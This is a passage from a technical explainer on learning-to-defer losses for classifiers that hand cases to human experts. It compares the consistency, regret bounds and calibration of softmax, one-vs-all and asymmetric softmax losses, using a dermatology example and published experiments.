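Charusaie and colleagues also prove a regret bound, which limits the excess deferral loss when training has not reached the minimum. If the average augmented softmax loss is within ε of its minimum, the deferral loss is within 4√(Kε) of its own minimum. For three classes and ε = 0.001, that is 0.22, or at most 22 extra errors per 100 patients. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) applies the same construction to several experts and starts from a known result for ordinary cross-entropy that leads to a sharper bound.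 An excess loss of t implies an excess error rate of at most √(2t), however many classes there are. Applying this to the imaginary problem and multiplying by the total weight, which is at most 2, gives 2√ε. For ε = 0.001, the limit is then about 6 extra errors per 100 patients. Both bounds shrink with the square root of ε, so halving either one requires dividing ε by four.

### Playing down the cases the expert gets right

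When the expert is right, the loss trains the classifier to get the case right too, which may waste the capacity of a small model. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add an adjustable weight α to the true-class term on those cases:

−(α · 1[m = y] + 1[m ≠ y]) · log s_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log s_⊥(x).

Setting α = 1 restores the original loss. With α = 0, the true-class term counts only on cases the expert gets wrong.

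Any value of α other than 1 makes the loss inconsistent, as Mozannar and Sontag note. Let a_k be the expert's accuracy on cases whose true class is k. The average weight on class k is then η_k · (1 − (1 − α)·a_k), while the weight on deferral is still a. Suppose η = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the dermatologist is right 60 per cent of the time whatever the diagnosis. With α = 0.5, the weight on the first class falls from 0.7 to 0.49. This is below the deferral weight of 0.6, so the system defers and makes 40 errors per 100 patients instead of 30. An α above 1 has the opposite effect. With α = 2 and the same dermatologist, the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a weight of 0.8 on its first class, so the software answers when it should defer.

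The weight can change which diagnosis the software gives. Suppose the class probabilities are η = (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and the expert is right half the time on the first class and never on the others. With α = 0.5, the classes get weights of 0.34, 0.40 and 0.15. The software therefore picks the second class, although the first is more probable.

Even so, a different α often raised accuracy in the 2020 experiments. On CIFAR-10, with the simulated expert who is perfect on k classes, α = 0.5 gave higher accuracy than α = 1 for every k from 1 to 9. The difference ranged from 0.01 percentage points at k = 2 to 1.3 points at k = 9. Deferring too often does little harm with this expert, who makes no mistakes on those k classes. In a test on synthetic data with two groups and only linear models, α = 0 did about as well as a system that had been told which group each case belonged to. α = 0.5 and α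 = 1 did worse, because a linear model could not both fit all the labels and adapt to the expert.

These gains mean that the best-performing version of the loss often lacked the consistency guarantee. This does not contradict the theory, which covers only the ideal case. Mozannar and Sontag recommend choosing α on validation data by training first with α = 1 and then fine-tuning on a smaller set for each candidate value.

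### Coverage on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network had 11 output units, ten for the classes and one for deferral. Mozannar and Sontag weakened it by using a smaller network and no data augmentation, so that the expert could improve on it. For k = 5 and α = 1, they varied the number of training images. With 1,000 images, the system answered 25.7 per cent of the test cases itself and was right on 62.8 per cent of those. With all 50,000, it answered 71.4 per cent itself and was right on 95.4 per cent of those. Coverage stayed between 46 and 50 per cent from 5,000 to 20,000 images, but the overall rise is what a deferral rule should produce, since a weaker classifier should defer more cases. Separately trained models kept about 70 per cent of cases at almost every training set size.

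Later tests have been less favourable to the original loss, mostly in settings that the 2020 experiments did not cover. Montreuil and colleagues (2026) compared losses for several experts on CIFAR-10 and two other real datasets. Only their own separate-heads loss remained stable as they added experts, preserved rare specialists and beat a standalone classifier on every dataset. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tested simulated experts whose accuracy changes over time, with some of the changes copied from real annotators. It kept the augmented softmax loss but let the deferral score depend on the time or on the expert's recent record, and this consistently outperformed the standard version.

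## Why can that loss put an expert's accuracy above 100 per cent?

The augmented softmax loss trains the deferral output towards a(x)/(1 + a(x)), so anyone who wants the expert accuracy itself has to undo the division. Write p for the deferral output s_⊥(x). Solving p = a/(1 + a) for a gives the estimate

â(x) = p / (1 − p).

The expert's estimated accuracy is the odds of the deferral output p, or p/(1 − p). Verma and Nalisnick derived this formula from Mozannar and Sontag's consistency proof and pointed out that it has no upper limit. For the photograph where the dermatologist's probability of being right is a = 0.6, the exact deferral output is 0.375, and 0.375/0.625 gives 0.6. If imperfect training leaves p at 0.45, the estimate is 0.82. At 0.55 it is 1.22, or an impossible 122 per cent.

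The class probabilities do not have this problem. The class outputs add up to 1 − p, so dividing each by 1 − p gives K numbers that sum to 1.

The formula also magnifies errors in p, because its slope is (1 + a)², where a is the expert's accuracy. A small error becomes about 2.6 times as large when a is 0.6, and four times as large when a is 1. For a dermatologist who is right 90 per cent of the time, p should be 0.474, and overestimating it by 0.03 is enough to push the estimated accuracy above 1.

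### Why the loss is still consistent

An expert's accuracy is at most 1, so at the exact minimum of the loss p is at most one half and the formula is correct. Consistency concerns only that minimum. Away from it, a softmax can output any p between 0 and 1, and a p above one half gives an accuracy above 1, which no expert can have. Verma and Nalisnick call the optimal solutions "fragile" for this reason.

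The decision can be right even when the estimate is impossible, because the decision depends only on which output is largest. At p = 0.55, the three diagnoses share the remaining 0.45, so the system defers, which is correct for this photograph. Whenever the estimate is above 1, p is above one half and therefore larger than every class output, so the system sends the patient to the dermatologist.

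Verma and Nalisnick give an example with two equally likely classes and an expert who is always right. The optimal outputs are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), where the last value is for deferral. Intuitively, one would expect deferral to get nearly all of the output, since the classifier is useless here. A network that outputs (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) makes the same correct decision, but the formula then gives an expert accuracy of 900 per cent. Verma and Nalisnick suggest that training may be finding solutions like this, which perform well without being optimal. Cao and colleagues blame the general overconfidence of deep networks.

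On a case that the expert gets right, the loss is smallest when the true class and deferral each have an output of one half, but a gradient step can still raise a deferral output that is already above one half. Suppose the expert is right and the outputs are 0.05 for the true class, 0.35 for a wrong class and 0.60 for deferral. The slopes of the loss for the three scores are −0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting half its slope from each score lowers the deferral score by 0.1 and the wrong class's score by 0.35. After the softmax, the deferral output has risen to 0.63, and the estimate of the expert's accuracy has gone from 1.5 to 1.67.

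### How often it happened on CIFAR-10

In 2022 Verma and Nalisnick measured this on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and 20 per cent on the other five. They trained a 28-layer network with the augmented softmax loss, and its estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100 per cent for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. The expert's true accuracy is at most 75 per cent on any image, so each of those estimates was more than 25 percentage points too high.

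To compute an ECE, they replaced every estimate above 1 with 1. The ECE was then 7.58 per cent, and the estimates were still too high overall. That figure looks too low for the expert they describe. If 39.4 per cent of cases have an estimate of 1 and a true accuracy of at most 0.75, those cases alone should add at least 0.394 × 0.25, or 9.9 percentage points, to an ECE with ordinary narrow bins. Perhaps the simulated expert was more accurate than described, or the two figures come from different sets of predictions.

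Later tests also found poor calibration after clipping. In 2023, Cao and colleagues measured the augmented softmax in eleven settings. Its ECE ranged from 3.95 per cent on hate speech to 22.92 per cent on ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs. The 2026 comparison by Montreuil and colleagues reports accuracy, not ECE, for its real datasets, so it does not update these figures.

### Clipping

Clipping keeps an estimate from exceeding 1, but the estimate can still be wrong. For the photograph with a = 0.6, an output of 0.55 gives an estimate of 1.22, which clipping reduces to 1, still 40 percentage points too high. An output of 0.45 gives 0.82, which is 22 points too high, and clipping leaves it unchanged. Cao and colleagues add that setting a lower cap would require knowing the expert's accuracy in advance, which is what the system is supposed to estimate.

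Clipped estimates also give misleading risks. The predicted chance that the expert is wrong is one minus the estimate, so it is exactly zero in every clipped case. Verma and Nalisnick found a false peak at zero in their CIFAR-10 results. They then tested HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. The expert was a second network that also received details such as the patient's age, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They compared the predicted and true errors using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The distance was 26.7 for the clipped softmax estimates, more than three times the distance for their own one-vs-all loss.

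### The raw deferral output

Although p lies between 0 and 1, using it directly as the expert's accuracy a gives an underestimate. Even with perfect training, p = a/(1 + a), which is too low by a²/(1 + a). For an expert who is always right, p is 0.5, and for the dermatologist with an accuracy of 0.6, it is 0.375.

Verma and Nalisnick tested this substitute in 2022 with a different simulated expert, who was always right on seven of the CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other three. The substitute's ECE was 37.15 per cent. Most of that error comes from the formula, which would give even a perfectly trained network that recognised every image an ECE of about 35 per cent. Its p would be 0.5 on the seven classes, where the expert's accuracy is 1, and 0.09 on the other three, where it is 0.1. When they replaced the training labels with random ones but kept the useful expert, the ECE was 39.06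 per cent. The raw output was well calibrated only when the expert guessed on every class, because a/(1 + a) is close to a when a is small.

The odds formula had an ECE of only 3.32 per cent with the useful expert, probably because that expert never errs on seven classes. The correct estimate for those classes is 1, so clipping corrects the estimates that exceed it. Clipping doesn't correct them for the expert whose accuracy is at most 75 per cent, because 1 is still too high.

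### Several experts

With several experts the formula has the same weakness, and the errors spread. If p_j is the output for deferring to expert j, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* gives the estimate of that expert's accuracy as

â_j(x) = p_j / (1 − Σ_i p_i),

where the sum runs over all the experts. Suppose two dermatologists each have an accuracy of 0.6, so that both exact outputs are 0.273. If the output for one drifts up to 0.40 at the expense of the class outputs, the estimate for that dermatologist becomes 1.22. The estimate for the other also rises, from 0.60 to 0.83, although that dermatologist's own output has not changed.

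A larger pool of experts makes this worse by shrinking the denominator. Its exact value is 1/(1 + A), where A is the sum of the experts' accuracies. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls A the expert aggregation term and notes that it grows in proportion to the number of experts. With two experts at 0.6, a drift of 0.05 in one output raises the other expert's estimated accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67. With ten such experts, the same drift raises every other estimate from 0.60 to 0.92.

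### Is softmax to blame?

Verma and Nalisnick attributed the problem to the softmax. Cao and colleagues disagreed and gave a counterexample without a softmax. It uses the construction of Charusaie and colleagues, which builds a deferral loss φ(y, g) + 1[m = y]·φ(⊥, g) from a multiclass loss φ. In the counterexample, φ is the ordinary one-vs-all loss for K + 1 classes, which gives each class its own yes-or-no problem and its own sigmoid.

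In this loss, the term φ(y, g) always labels deferral as wrong, and the term φ(⊥, g) labels it as right whenever the expert is right. At a fixed x, the deferral score is therefore trained on a negative label with weight 1 and a positive label with weight a. With the logistic loss, the best sigmoid output is the positive label's share of the total weight, a/(1 + a). This is the same target as before, so recovering a requires the same odds formula. Verma and Nalisnick's own one-vs-all loss avoids the problem by dropping the contradictory negative label when the expert is right.

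The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers every symmetric multiclass loss φ, meaning one that is unchanged when the classes are renumbered and their scores rearranged to match. Cross-entropy and the ordinary one-vs-all loss are both symmetric. In the theorem, an estimator is a function that turns the K + 1 scores into K class probabilities and an expert accuracy, and that gives the true values at every exact minimum. If φ is symmetric and consistent, and the deferral loss has any estimator, then it has one whose expert accuracy is unbounded. Every bounded estimator agrees with the unbounded one at all scores that are an exact minimum for some possible class probabilities and expert accuracy, so they can differ only at other scores.

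The K class probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. With two classes, the probability of the first class and the expert's accuracy can together be any point in a square, whereas three outputs that sum to 1 form a triangle. The points of the square correspond to the part of the triangle where the deferral output p is at most one half. The remaining quarter of the triangle, at the deferral corner, doesn't correspond to any possible pair of class probability and expert accuracy. Intuitively, a symmetric loss cannot exclude the deferral corner and keep the other two, because it treats all three alike.

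The proof uses the same idea. Take a lesion with η = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and a dermatologist who is right 20 per cent of the time. Dividing by 1.2 gives target outputs of (0.750, 0.042, 0.042, 0.167), with deferral last. Because φ is symmetric, swapping the scores for the first class and deferral gives the scores that exactly minimise the loss for an ordinary four-class problem with probabilities (0.167, 0.042, 0.042, 0.750). These are valid probabilities for four classes, but in a deferral system they imply an expert accuracy of 0.75/0.25, or 300 per cent. The implied accuracy grows without limit as the original probability of the first class approaches 1 and the expert's true accuracy approaches 0.

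### What the theorem rules out

By the theorem, no loss built in this way from a symmetric φ can keep its estimates below 1 without a patch. Clipping is one of many possible patches. Another is to use (1 − p)/p whenever p is above one half, so that outputs of 0.55 and 0.9 give estimates of 0.82 and 0.11. This second patch is absurd because it lowers the expert's estimated accuracy as the preference for the expert grows. But both patches are correct at every exact minimum, so the theory of the minimum gives no reason to prefer either.

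The theorem does not imply that these losses are inconsistent, and it does not determine how often a trained network goes above one half or how large the ECE will be. It is also not an argument against softmax with an asymmetric φ. Cao and colleagues show that their asymmetric softmax and Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all loss come from the same construction, each with a φ that treats deferral differently from the classes.

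Their 2023 experiments included the symmetric one-vs-all loss, which lets us separate the effect of symmetry from that of the softmax. On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 75 per cent of the time on the first 20, 40 or 60 classes and guessed on the rest. On the other datasets, the expert's answers were based on real people's labels. The table gives the ECE of the expert accuracy after clipping, in per cent.

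| Setting | Augmented softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, expert good on 20 classes | 5.07 | 5.57 |
| CIFAR-100, expert good on 40 classes | 12.82 | 7.14 |
| CIFAR-100, expert good on 60 classes | 18.70 | 7.47 |
| CIFAR-10H | 6.64 | 2.46 |
| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise level 95 | 22.92 | 11.68 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 6.73 |

Both asymmetric losses had a lower ECE than either symmetric loss in all eleven settings, which fits the theorem. But on hate speech and on ImageNet-16H at this noise level, Verma and Nalisnick's loss improved on the symmetric one-vs-all loss by only about 0.1 percentage points or less. Replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids while keeping the symmetry cut the ECE by about half or more in four of the seven rows. Cao and colleagues are right that softmax does not cause the missing upper limit, but in these tests the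 symmetric softmax loss often had a much larger ECE than the symmetric one-vs-all loss.

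## Does the one-vs-all loss give valid probabilities and stay consistent?

Verma and Nalisnick designed their one-vs-all loss so that the estimate of the expert's accuracy could never exceed 1. The loss replaces the shared softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no problems, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. It is consistent, and every output lies between 0 and 1. But the K class outputs no longer have to add up to 1, which can distort the comparison between the classifier and the expert.

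### The K + 1 problems

With three diagnoses there are four problems: whether the lesion is a mole, whether it is a melanoma, whether it is a keratosis, and whether the dermatologist is right. If the lesion is a melanoma and the dermatologist recognises it, the labels are no, yes, no and yes. If the dermatologist answers "mole" instead, only the last label changes.

Each problem has its own score, and all of them use the same binary loss ψ. A "yes" label adds ψ(g) to the total, which pushes the score g up, and a "no" label adds ψ(−g), which pushes it down. The full loss on one example is

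ψ(g_y(x)) + Σ_{k≠y} ψ(−g_k(x)) + 1[m = y] · ψ(g_⊥(x)) + 1[m ≠ y] · ψ(−g_⊥(x)).

Verma and Nalisnick used the logistic loss, ψ(v) = log(1 + exp(−v)), in their experiments. The sigmoid function σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) then turns each score into a probability, so the estimates are η̂_k(x) = σ(g_k(x)) for the classes and â(x) = σ(g_⊥(x)) for the expert. The system still defers when the deferral score is at least as high as every class score.

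At a fixed x, let θ be the true probability that the answer to one of these problems is yes. The expected logistic loss is θ·ψ(v) + (1 − θ)·ψ(−v), and its slope is σ(v) − θ. The slope rises with v, so the loss is smallest where σ(v) = θ. Since each score appears in only one problem, the K + 1 minimisations don't interfere with each other, and the optimum is η̂_k(x) = η_k(x) and â(x) = a(x). (If θ is exactly 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as the score heads to minus or plus infinity.)

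For the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, the four outputs are

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6).

The scores behind these outputs are 0, −0.85, −1.39 and 0.41. The last is the highest, so the system sends the patient to the dermatologist. The last output, 0.6, is already the expert's accuracy, so no odds formula is needed. If the fee changes, the clinic can subtract the new fee from 0.6 without retraining.

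### The consistency proof

Verma and Nalisnick prove consistency using output codes, a general method for splitting a multiclass problem into binary ones. An output code is a table with a row for each possible true class and a column for each binary problem. The usual one-vs-all table is fixed, but here the last column depends on the expert's answer. If the dermatologist says "melanoma", the table is as follows.

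| True diagnosis | Mole? | Melanoma? | Keratosis? | Expert right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | yes | no | no | no |
| Melanoma | no | yes | no | yes |
| Keratosis | no | no | yes | no |

Training uses the row of the true diagnosis, and adding up ψ(g) for each "yes" and ψ(−g) for each "no" gives the loss above.

The proof needs two conditions. First, ψ must be strictly proper, meaning that a single score minimises the expected binary loss and this score is a strictly increasing function of θ. For the logistic loss, that function is the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). The inverse function, which turns scores back into probabilities, must also be continuous. Second, training must range over all measurable functions, so that every input can have its own best scores. Under these conditions, a higher score always means a higher true probability, even across problems, because they share the same ψ.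 Picking the highest score therefore picks the largest of η_1(x) to η_K(x) and a(x), which is the best deferral rule.

The published proof has four cases, based on the signs of the scores, and the last is incomplete. When all K + 1 scores are negative, Verma and Nalisnick only remark that ordinary one-vs-all classifiers would output "none of the above". An increasing function preserves the order of negative scores too, which closes the gap. For example, with η = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and a = 0.45, the class scores are −0.41, −0.62 and −1.10, and deferral correctly has the highest score, −0.20.

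Strict properness matters. The hinge loss, ψ(v) = max(0, 1 − v), is consistent for ordinary two-class problems but fails here. Its expected value is smallest at v = 1 when θ is above one half and at v = −1 when θ is below it. That is enough for a single yes-or-no problem, but deferral depends on which of several probabilities is largest, and the minimizer shows only whether each one is above or below one half.

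Suppose again that η = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). If the dermatologist is right 30 per cent of the time, all four scores are −1. A system that defers on ties then makes 70 errors per 100 patients, when the classifier could have made 60. If the dermatologist is right 45 per cent of the time, the scores are the same, but a system that lets the classifier answer on ties makes at least 60 errors, when deferring would have made 55. No rule for breaking ties can get both cases right, because the scores are identical.

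### Why the theorem on symmetric losses does not apply

Cao and colleagues prove that losses of the form φ(y, g) + 1[m = y]·φ(⊥, g) always allow an unbounded estimate of the expert's accuracy when φ is symmetric. The one-vs-all loss has this form, but its φ is not symmetric, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The term φ(y, g) applies to every example and includes a "no" label for deferral. When the expert is right, the second term has to add a "yes" label and also cancel that "no". It must therefore be

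φ(⊥, g) = ψ(g_⊥) − ψ(−g_⊥),

which for the logistic loss simplifies to −g_⊥. This term contains only the deferral score, while φ(y, g) contains all K + 1 scores. Exchanging deferral with one of the classes changes the loss, so the theorem has nothing to say about it.

The cancelled label also changes the target, which was a/(1 + a) in the symmetric one-vs-all loss. In Verma and Nalisnick's version, the "no" and "yes" labels for deferral have weights 1 − a and a, which sum to 1, so the sigmoid output settles at a.

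The proof of the theorem swaps the deferral score with a class score to get an ordinary (K + 1)-class problem in which "deferral" has a probability above one half. This step fails for the one-vs-all loss. If β is the probability of the deferral class in such a problem, the slope of the expected logistic loss with respect to g_⊥ is (1 − β)·σ(g_⊥) − β. For β = 0.375, the slope is zero at σ(g_⊥) = 0.6, the dermatologist's true accuracy. For β = 0.75, it is negative at every score, so minimizing the loss pushes the score up without limit, and the sigmoid output approaches 1 without exceeding it. With the symmetric losses, β = 0.75 would give an accuracy of 300 per cent.

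### Valid, calibrated and consistent

An output between 0 and 1 is a valid probability, but it may not be calibrated. If a network gives a 0.95 probability that the dermatologist is right for every photograph, and the dermatologist is right on 60 per cent of them, each estimate is valid but the ECE is 35 per cent.

Verma and Nalisnick prove that the one-vs-all loss is a "calibrated surrogate", where "calibrated" refers to decisions rather than probabilities. The same argument gives exactly calibrated probabilities only at the exact minimum of the loss, where â(x) equals a(x). No trained network reaches that minimum, so it matters how fast the guarantees weaken as training falls short of it.

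### A regret bound

Montreuil and colleagues note that earlier analyses of the one-vs-all loss establish consistency but give no explicit constant for a regret bound. The calculation below adapts the method they use for their own loss to the one-vs-all loss, and the logistic version gives an unusually simple result.

Fix an input. For each action i, let v_i be the true probability that it is right, which is η_k(x) for class k and a(x) for deferral, and let v̂_i be the estimate. Suppose that i is the best action but the system chooses j. It does so because v̂_j is at least as large as v̂_i, and therefore

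v_i − v_j ≤ |v_i − v̂_i| + |v_j − v̂_j|.

A wrong choice between answering and deferring lowers the probability of being correct by at most the sum of the two estimation errors. If the true probabilities of being correct are 0.5 for the best class and 0.6 for the dermatologist, but the estimates are 0.56 and 0.55, the system answers when it should defer. This lowers the probability of being correct by 0.10, which is less than the 0.11 sum of the two errors.

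The next step connects these errors to the loss. In each yes-or-no problem, the amount by which the expected logistic loss exceeds its minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the estimate. Write D_i for this excess. Pinsker's inequality states that D_i is at least 2(v_i − v̂_i)². The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so

(|v_i − v̂_i| + |v_j − v̂_j|)² ≤ 2(v_i − v̂_i)² + 2(v_j − v̂_j)² ≤ D_i + D_j.

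The excesses in the other problems are never negative, so D_i + D_j is at most the total excess at this input. The cost of the wrong choice is then at most the square root of that total. Averaging over inputs preserves the inequality, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The result is

excess deferral loss ≤ √(excess surrogate loss).

With an excess surrogate loss of 0.001, there are at most about 3 extra errors per 100 patients. The sharper bound for the augmented softmax loss was 6, but the two losses have different scales, so these numbers don't show which loss is better.

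The constant in the bound cannot be improved. Suppose the best class has probability 0.55 and the expert's accuracy is 0.45, but the system estimates both at 0.5 and defers. It then makes 10 extra errors per 100 patients. If the other estimates are exact, the excess loss is 0.01002. Its square root is 0.1001, so the bound is 10.01 extra errors per 100 patients.

The bound has no explicit factor for the number of classes or experts, because a wrong choice involves only two actions. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* extends the loss by giving each expert a yes-or-no problem and a sigmoid, and proves consistency under the same two conditions. The estimate for one dermatologist no longer depends on the score for another, so errors cannot spread through a shared denominator as they do with the softmax. But the excess loss on the right-hand side of the bound is a sum over all the yes-or-no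 problems. If training leaves an excess of 0.001 in each, one expert and three classes give a total of 0.004 and a limit of 6 extra errors per 100, while one expert and 99 classes give a total of 0.1 and a limit of 32.

A similar argument bounds the calibration error. The ECE is at most the average distance between â(x) and a(x), which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half the excess loss in the expert's own problem. If that excess is 0.001, the ECE is below 2.3 per cent. The probabilities are therefore approximately calibrated near the minimum, but in practice nobody knows the minimum, so nobody can tell how far a network is from it.

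### Calibration in the 2022 experiments

Verma and Nalisnick first repeated the CIFAR-10 test in which the augmented softmax loss had often given estimates of the expert's accuracy above 100 per cent. With the same network and training settings, the one-vs-all loss had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.01 per cent, compared with 7.58 per cent for the clipped softmax estimates. Its predicted risks clustered closer to the true error rates and did not have the softmax estimates' false peak at zero.

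A second test in 2022 varied the expert and the training labels. The useful expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, while the random expert guessed on all ten. The labels were either real or random. The table gives the ECE, in per cent, of the expert's estimated accuracy, averaged over six runs. "Raw output" means the softmax deferral output without the odds formula.

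| Condition | One-vs-all | Softmax with odds formula | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert, random labels | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Random expert, real labels | 0.68 | 3.72 | 2.83 |
| Useful expert, random labels | 2.05 | 2.07 | 39.06 |
| Useful expert, real labels | 1.68 | 3.32 | 37.15 |

The one-vs-all loss had the lowest ECE except when both the expert and the labels were random. The raw softmax output's ECE of 0.04 in that case looks like luck. An expert who guesses among ten classes has an accuracy of 0.1. A perfectly trained softmax would output 0.091, which is 0.9 percentage points too low, while the odds formula would give exactly 0.1. Yet the raw output had a lower measured error than the odds formula, which suggests that a small training error happened to cancel the raw output's bias. With a useful expert and random labels, the one-vs-all loss and the odds formula have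 nearly the same ECE.

These figures cover only the expert's side of the comparison that the deferral rule makes. Verma and Nalisnick also measured the ECE of the classifier's confidence in its top class. With real labels and the useful expert, it was 6.92 per cent for the one-vs-all loss and 7.92 per cent for the softmax. The one-vs-all system therefore compared a fairly accurate estimate for the expert with a much less accurate one for the classifier. Verma and Nalisnick left the classifier's calibration out of the main study because standard corrections after training can improve it for either loss.

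In the HAM10000 test on skin lesions, a second network served as the expert and recognised 95 per cent of ordinary moles but only 21 per cent of melanomas. The Wasserstein distance between the expert's predicted and true errors was 8.02 for the one-vs-all loss and 26.72 for the clipped softmax estimates.

This is a large difference, but the distance compares whole distributions, so it is a limited measure of accuracy for individual patients. If the expert's true error rate is 0.1 on half the lesions and 0.4 on the other half, a system that swaps the two rates misestimates the error on every lesion and still has a distance of zero. A network's mistakes may also be easier for another network to predict than a dermatologist's.

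In 2023, Cao and colleagues also found that the one-vs-all loss had a lower ECE than the augmented softmax on CIFAR-100, hate speech and ImageNet-16H, though their asymmetric softmax usually had an even lower ECE.

### Accuracy and deferral budgets

In Verma and Nalisnick's 2022 experiments, the one-vs-all loss gave better probabilities without lowering accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right 70 per cent of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the others, the one-vs-all system was slightly but consistently more accurate than the softmax system for k from 2 to 8. The gap was largest when the system answered only 20 to 30 per cent of cases itself. Verma and Nalisnick ran both losses without the extra weight α, because only α = 1 gives consistency. Mozannar and Sontag had often got better results with other values of α, so the comparison did not use the softmax loss at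 its best.

They also tested accuracy under a deferral budget, which caps the share of cases that the expert can take. A clinic, for example, might be able to send only one patient in five to the dermatologist. The system defers only cases where the deferral output exceeds the largest class output, starting with the largest gap and stopping if it reaches the cap.

When the number of deferrals is limited, the sizes of the outputs matter as well as their order, and the augmented softmax can rank cases in the wrong order even when training is perfect. Suppose one lesion has a largest class probability of 0.5 and an expert accuracy of 0.9, and another has 0.2 and 0.55. Deferring the first gains 0.40 and deferring the second gains 0.35, so the first should have priority. But the softmax outputs are divided by 1 + a, where a is the expert accuracy, which shrinks the gaps to 0.21 and 0.23 and reverses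 the order. The one-vs-all outputs are not divided this way, so they keep the right order.

The one-vs-all loss was competitive on all three datasets (hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions) and did best on the first two. Besides the softmax, the comparison included a method that defers the classifier's least certain cases, one that assumes the expert is equally accurate on every input, and differentiable triage, which trains a separate system for each budget. In Cao and colleagues' 2023 tests, though, the asymmetric softmax made fewer errors than the one-vs-all loss under the same kind of budget.

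### Class outputs that do not sum to 1

At the exact minimum, the class outputs equal the true class probabilities and so add up to 1, but the loss does not force them to add up to 1 anywhere else. If all the scores start at zero, each class output is 0.5, and with 100 classes they sum to 50. Verma and Nalisnick say the main drawback of their approach is that the class probabilities are no longer normalised. They treat only the top output as a probability estimate, which is a limitation for a dermatologist who wants to know how likely the second diagnosis is.

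The same problem can affect the deferral decision. Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which three class outputs are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 and the best expert's estimated accuracy is 0.70. The class outputs sum to 2.19, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses can't sum to more than 1. The system answers because 0.77 is above 0.70, even though the three outputs are nearly equal and give little indication of which diagnosis is right. A softmax over the classes alone might give (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for the same photograph, and the system would then defer.

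The distortion can also favour the expert. Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the class outputs are half as large, at 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, and the system's estimate of the dermatologist's accuracy is correct at 0.6. The system defers because 0.6 is greater than 0.35, which leads to 40 errors per 100 such patients instead of 30.

Both kinds of error can persist after training. If each class score has a free constant term, minimizing the training loss makes the average output for each class equal to that class's frequency in the data. The outputs then sum to 1 on average over the training set, even if the total is too high for some photographs and too low for others, so checking the average would not reveal these errors.

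One possible patch is to divide the class outputs by their sum before comparing them with the expert. In the example from Montreuil and colleagues, this gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the system defers. At the exact minimum, the division changes nothing, so the system still follows the best rule there. As with clipping, though, theory about the minimum cannot show that the division helps anywhere else.

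It is less clear how often the distortion changes real decisions. The example is only an illustration, and the bound above limits the total damage from all estimation errors, including this one. In 2026 tests by Montreuil and colleagues, accuracy fell under the one-vs-all loss as they added redundant experts, but the tests do not show whether the class outputs caused the drop.

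## Does the asymmetric softmax give valid probabilities and stay consistent?

Verma and Nalisnick accepted class outputs that don't sum to 1 so that they could get a valid estimate of the expert's accuracy. They argued that calibrating the whole vector of class probabilities is nearly impossible anyway. With the asymmetric softmax, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, the class outputs always sum to 1 and the estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. Its loss is consistent but no longer convex in the scores.

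### The function

The class outputs come from an ordinary softmax over the K classes, which ignores the deferral score:

η̂_k(x) = exp(g_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x)).

For the expert output, let T(x) be the sum of exp(g_k(x)) over all the classes except the one with the highest score. (If several classes tie for the highest score, T leaves out only one of them.) The estimate of the expert's accuracy is

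â(x) = exp(g_⊥(x)) / (exp(g_⊥(x)) + T(x)).

This is the usual softmax formula for deferral, with the largest class term removed from the denominator. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues call the method a "normalized projection" in *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025).

For the photograph with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a = 0.6, suppose the class scores are log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2 and the deferral score is log 0.75. The exponentials of the class scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which already sum to 1, so they are the class outputs. Leaving out the largest gives T = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the expert output is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The deferral score is the highest of the four, so the system sends the patient to the dermatologist.

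### Why the largest term has to go

The expert output is always between 0 and 1, because exp(g_⊥) and T are both positive. The function also keeps the largest score largest. If g_top is the highest class score, the output for that class is

exp(g_top) / (exp(g_top) + T),

since adding T to the top class's own term gives the full softmax denominator. The outputs for the top class and the expert therefore both have the form t/(t + T), with the same T. This expression rises with t, so whichever of the two has the higher score also has the higher output. Comparing scores and comparing probabilities always lead to the same decision.

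A denominator with all K + 1 terms would also keep the expert output between 0 and 1, but it would break this link. For the same photograph, the expert output would be 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, which is below the top class's 0.5 even though the deferral score is higher. If the clinic trained a system with that denominator and the dermatologist's accuracy was 0.4, the deferral score would settle at log 0.67, above the top class's log 0.5, and the system would wrongly defer. With the largest term left out, the score would settle at log 0.33 and the software would answer.

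### The loss and its consistency

The loss of Cao and colleagues adds ordinary cross-entropy for the class to a yes-or-no log-loss for the expert:

−log η̂_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log â(x) − 1[m ≠ y] · log(1 − â(x)).

If the lesion in the photograph is a mole, the first term is 0.693. The expert's part is 0.511 if the dermatologist is right and 0.916 if not.

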